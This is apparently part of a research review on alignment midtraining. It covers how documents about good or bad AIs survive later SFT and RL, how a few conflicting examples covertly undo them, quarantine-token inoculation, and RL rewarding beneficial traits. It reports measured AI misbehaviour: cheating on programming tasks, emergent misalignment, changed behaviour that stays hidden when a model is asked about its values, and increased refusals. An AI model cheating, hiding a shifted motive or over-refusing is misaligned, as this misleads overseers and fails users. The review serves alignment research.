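OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the documents from *Alignment Pretraining* in a more realistic pipeline. The researchers made three versions of a base model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, another on 340 million tokens about badly behaved ones, and the third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training that might hide the documents' effect.

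On the multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. In other tests, that order mostly didn't hold. On most of the chat tests, which covered deception, harmful advice and similar problems, the versions trained on documents about good and bad AIs scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version trained without the documents. On one test of concern for human well-being, the version trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, the three versions' average scores didn't differ significantly.

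OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may have made it more salient to the models, however the AIs in those documents behaved. That would fit the odd result in *Alignment Pretraining*, where training on documents about bad AI behaviour led to better behaviour after post-training.

On every chat test except one about blackmail, all three versions behaved better as RL went on. The good documents came to matter less partly because the version without them was improving too, so it would be misleading to say that RL erased what they had taught. When OpenAI says that an effect tends to disappear, it is referring to the harm from documents about bad AIs. The documents about good AIs may never have had much influence on the agent tests.

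*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that associated helpful AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a 26-question test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning, even though the documents contained about 5.1 million tokens and the questions and answers only 0.2 million. The larger quantity of text about compassion therefore didn't make the behaviour last.

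### When a few examples conflict

Baines and colleagues built a setting that let them control how closely later training agreed with the documents. In an invented world, a model assigns crews to trading voyages. It can choose the cheapest crew, or it can follow a charter that never mentions price. Under the charter, the model checks each crew's qualifications and then favours, for example, crews that have had the least work that year.

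They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open base model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow the charter. After general instruction tuning, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest, so the examples taught the task without showing whether the motive was to follow the charter or to minimise cost. On new voyages where the two motives led to different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

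The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones in which the cheapest crew was chosen in violation of the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Its answers in conversation hardly changed. It still gave the clauses correctly and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit, so a developer who only asked it about its values would have missed the change.

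Results from a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, help explain why so few examples were enough. The table shows how often the model followed the charter after 50 million tokens of each kind of document.

| Documents | No conflicting examples | 2% favour the charter | 2% favour profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 65% | 88% | 9% |
| Unrelated | 22% | 65% | 8% |
| About profit | 12% | 67% | 3% |

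Without any charter documents, 164 examples that favoured the charter raised the rate from 22% to 65%, the same increase that 50 million tokens of charter documents produced. When 164 examples favoured profit instead, the documents made almost no difference. The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives, and the documents had a large effect only when no examples favoured one motive over the other.

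The next-token loss used in SFT explains this fairly well. It trains the model to match how often each choice appears in the examples. Once some examples cover voyages where the motives conflict, the model can learn directly what to do on such voyages. This also explains a result from GLM-4.5-Air, where most of the documents' effect disappeared when 10% of the examples favoured the charter and another 10% favoured profit. If the examples had only been evidence about the dispatcher's character, they should have cancelled out and left the model with the motive from the documents.

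Conflicting examples also made the model more sensitive to price. When it was trained without them, it kept following the charter even as the researchers made the charter's crew more expensive. When 2% of the training examples favoured profit, it followed the charter much less often as the price difference grew.

Li and colleagues' safety documents held up somewhat better. Baines and colleagues repeated that experiment on Qwen2.5 32B, replacing some of the good examples with bad ones.

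| Bad examples | With documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

When 2% of the examples were bad, the documents still helped, but the odds of misbehaviour had risen about sevenfold. At 20%, the model trained on the documents misbehaved 67% of the time, as often as the original assistant. Qwen3 32B was more robust and didn't reach its original rate until 80% of the examples were bad.

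### Why the results differ

The studies used different later training, which accounts for much of the disagreement.

| Study | Later training | Relation to the documents | Effect afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alignment Pretraining* | SFT and DPO | mostly about other risks | large |
| Kutasov and colleagues | RL for harmlessness | supports them | lead kept |
| OpenAI | SFT and RLVR on reasoning | unrelated | small, or unclear |
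| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | SFT on instructions | unrelated | lost |
| Baines and colleagues | SFT on assignments | fits either motive | large |
| Baines and colleagues | the same, with 2% conflicting | partly opposes them | mostly lost |

Conflict with later data is the best-supported explanation, because Baines and colleagues varied only that, keeping the model, the documents and the number of examples the same. But conflict can't explain why the effect was small or absent in the studies where later training was unrelated. In those studies, the content of the documents and the way the researchers tested the model also matter.

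The documents in *Alignment Pretraining* show an AI choosing between two actions, and the model is tested on the same kind of choice. OpenAI used the same documents but also tested the model on long tasks with tools, which the documents describe only from the outside, if at all. Baines and colleagues' usual charter documents included worked examples of dispatchers applying the rules. To measure how much these demonstrations matter, they replaced them with general descriptions. Gemma 3 12B followed the charter 65% of the time with the worked examples, 37% with the general descriptions and 22% with unrelated documents.

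The models also did poorly on rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. The researchers fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on examples that followed the charter but never depended on two of the seven clauses that can decide an assignment. On voyages decided by those two clauses, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never seen the charter. Gemma 3 27B improved only from 26% to 37%.

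In another experiment, fine-tuning on some rules weakened others. Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about Python 4, an invented version of the programming language with eight unusual rules, and then fine-tuned them on programs that used only four of them. Fine-tuning reduced GLM-4.5-Air's use of the other four rules from 75% to 50% of the tests that called for them, and the 12-billion-weight model's from 48% to 9%. None of the example programs broke these rules on a task that called for them, so the models may have just learned to write programs like the examples. A constitution has the same problem if post-training covers only some of its principles.

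The effect of charter documents also depended on whether SFT or RL followed them. With Gemma 4 26B, they raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when followed by SFT, but by only 8 points when followed by RL without written reasoning, although both used assignments that fitted either motive. One likely reason is that picking the lowest price is easier than applying the charter's rules in order. A model that looks for the cheapest crew would make fewer mistakes and so earn more reward, even though the RL never rewards profit itself. When the models reasoned before answering, they sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Kutasov and colleagues' RL, by contrast, rewarded harmlessness directly.

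Model size has a less regular effect. Charter documents made no difference to Gemma 3 4B at any dose, but they clearly affected the models with 12 billion weights or more. Yet the models in *Alignment Pretraining* changed a great deal with only 6.9 billion weights. The difference in tasks may explain this. A small model can learn to answer like the AIs in its documents, but a model may need to be larger to use documents to infer the motive behind ambiguous examples.

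### Preparing a model for bad data

Documents can also prepare a model for harmful examples by explaining beforehand what they mean. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to the vocabulary of Nemotron 3 Super's 120-billion-weight base model. They then trained the model on documents in which the token marks a quarantine mode. The documents describe AIs that misbehave in this mode so that researchers can study them, but behave well outside it.

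Next they taught the model to chat and fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations full of risky advice, with an instruction saying it was in quarantine mode. When they then tested it without the token, it gave risky advice 21% of the time and misbehaved in 17% of broader tests. Without the documents, the same fine-tuning led to rates of 49% and 41%. The model still picked up harmless features of the training data, such as writing in German or in Shakespearean style.

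This worked where *Alignment Pretraining* had failed, probably because the documents addressed the bad examples directly. General text about good AIs leaves open what giving bad advice implies about the model's character, whereas these documents supplied an innocent explanation. But plain inoculation prompting, which needs no midtraining, worked at least as well. Prompts that resembled the quarantine instructions brought some of the misbehaviour back even without the token, and the midtraining method didn't work reliably on models from the same family with 30 billion and 550 billion weights. It also requires whoever does the later training to label the bad data, which someone trying to remove the safeguards wouldn't do. Khursheed and colleagues cite a related failure found by Jose and Stastny, in which documents presenting cheating as acceptable didn't prevent emergent misalignment once a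 model had learned to cheat.

### Rewarding good traits

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) take the second approach in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that tested each trait in 12 fields, such as medicine, law and engineering, along with criteria for grading the replies. The conversations were meant to be hard enough that neither refusing nor doing as the user asked would earn a good score.

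These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise standard RL run. The researchers compared the resulting model with one trained from the same starting point and with the same amount of compute, but only on the standard data. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 independently built tests of safety, honesty and benefit to users, and scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. It was significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

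Two further runs suggest that the model learned something general. In one, all the added conversations were about health, but the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. In the other, the researchers kept the original conversations from all 12 fields but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. The model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the traits had significantly improved its scores on seven. The earlier gains therefore came from rewarding the traits, and not just from the subject matter of the conversations.

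Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the standard model, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when only cases where neither model refused were counted. It also improved on 14 of 16 tests built from real user data, which it would be less likely to recognise as tests, though the average gain on those was smaller, at 3.6 points.

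These results concern whether the traits carry over to new situations, not whether they survive later training, because the trait reward stayed in the mixture until the end of the run. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested the finished model under two kinds of pressure. The first was an instruction to give bad medical guidance. Across five health and mental health tests, the standard model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. An instruction to give careful guidance helped both models about equally, so the trait training hadn't simply made the model ignore instructions.

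In the second, the researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far scores fell for the trait-trained model and for a model that hadn't yet been through RL.

| Test | Fall without RL | Fall after trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals | 0.46 | 0.07 |
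| Following OpenAI's written rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

On average, the trait-trained model's scores fell 0.07 less on the two health tests and 0.26 less on the three broader ones. Trait training may therefore limit emergent misalignment, but this comparison can't establish that, because the trait-trained model had been through an entire RL run, 95% of it on standard data, and the other model had been through none. Khursheed and colleagues describe the comparison as compute-matched, but only the earlier tests used a compute-matched model. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of RL of any kind might make some good behaviour harder to remove. Fine-tuning the standard RL model on the same bad advice would show how much the trait reward contributes.

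Whichever explanation is right, the earlier training mainly limited the spread of damage to other subjects. It did little to protect the model's medical advice, which became almost as bad as the new data was designed to make it. Similarly, Khursheed and colleagues' character-trained models learned the cheating that RL rewarded, but they cheated less often than the original model on writing tasks that the reward didn't cover.
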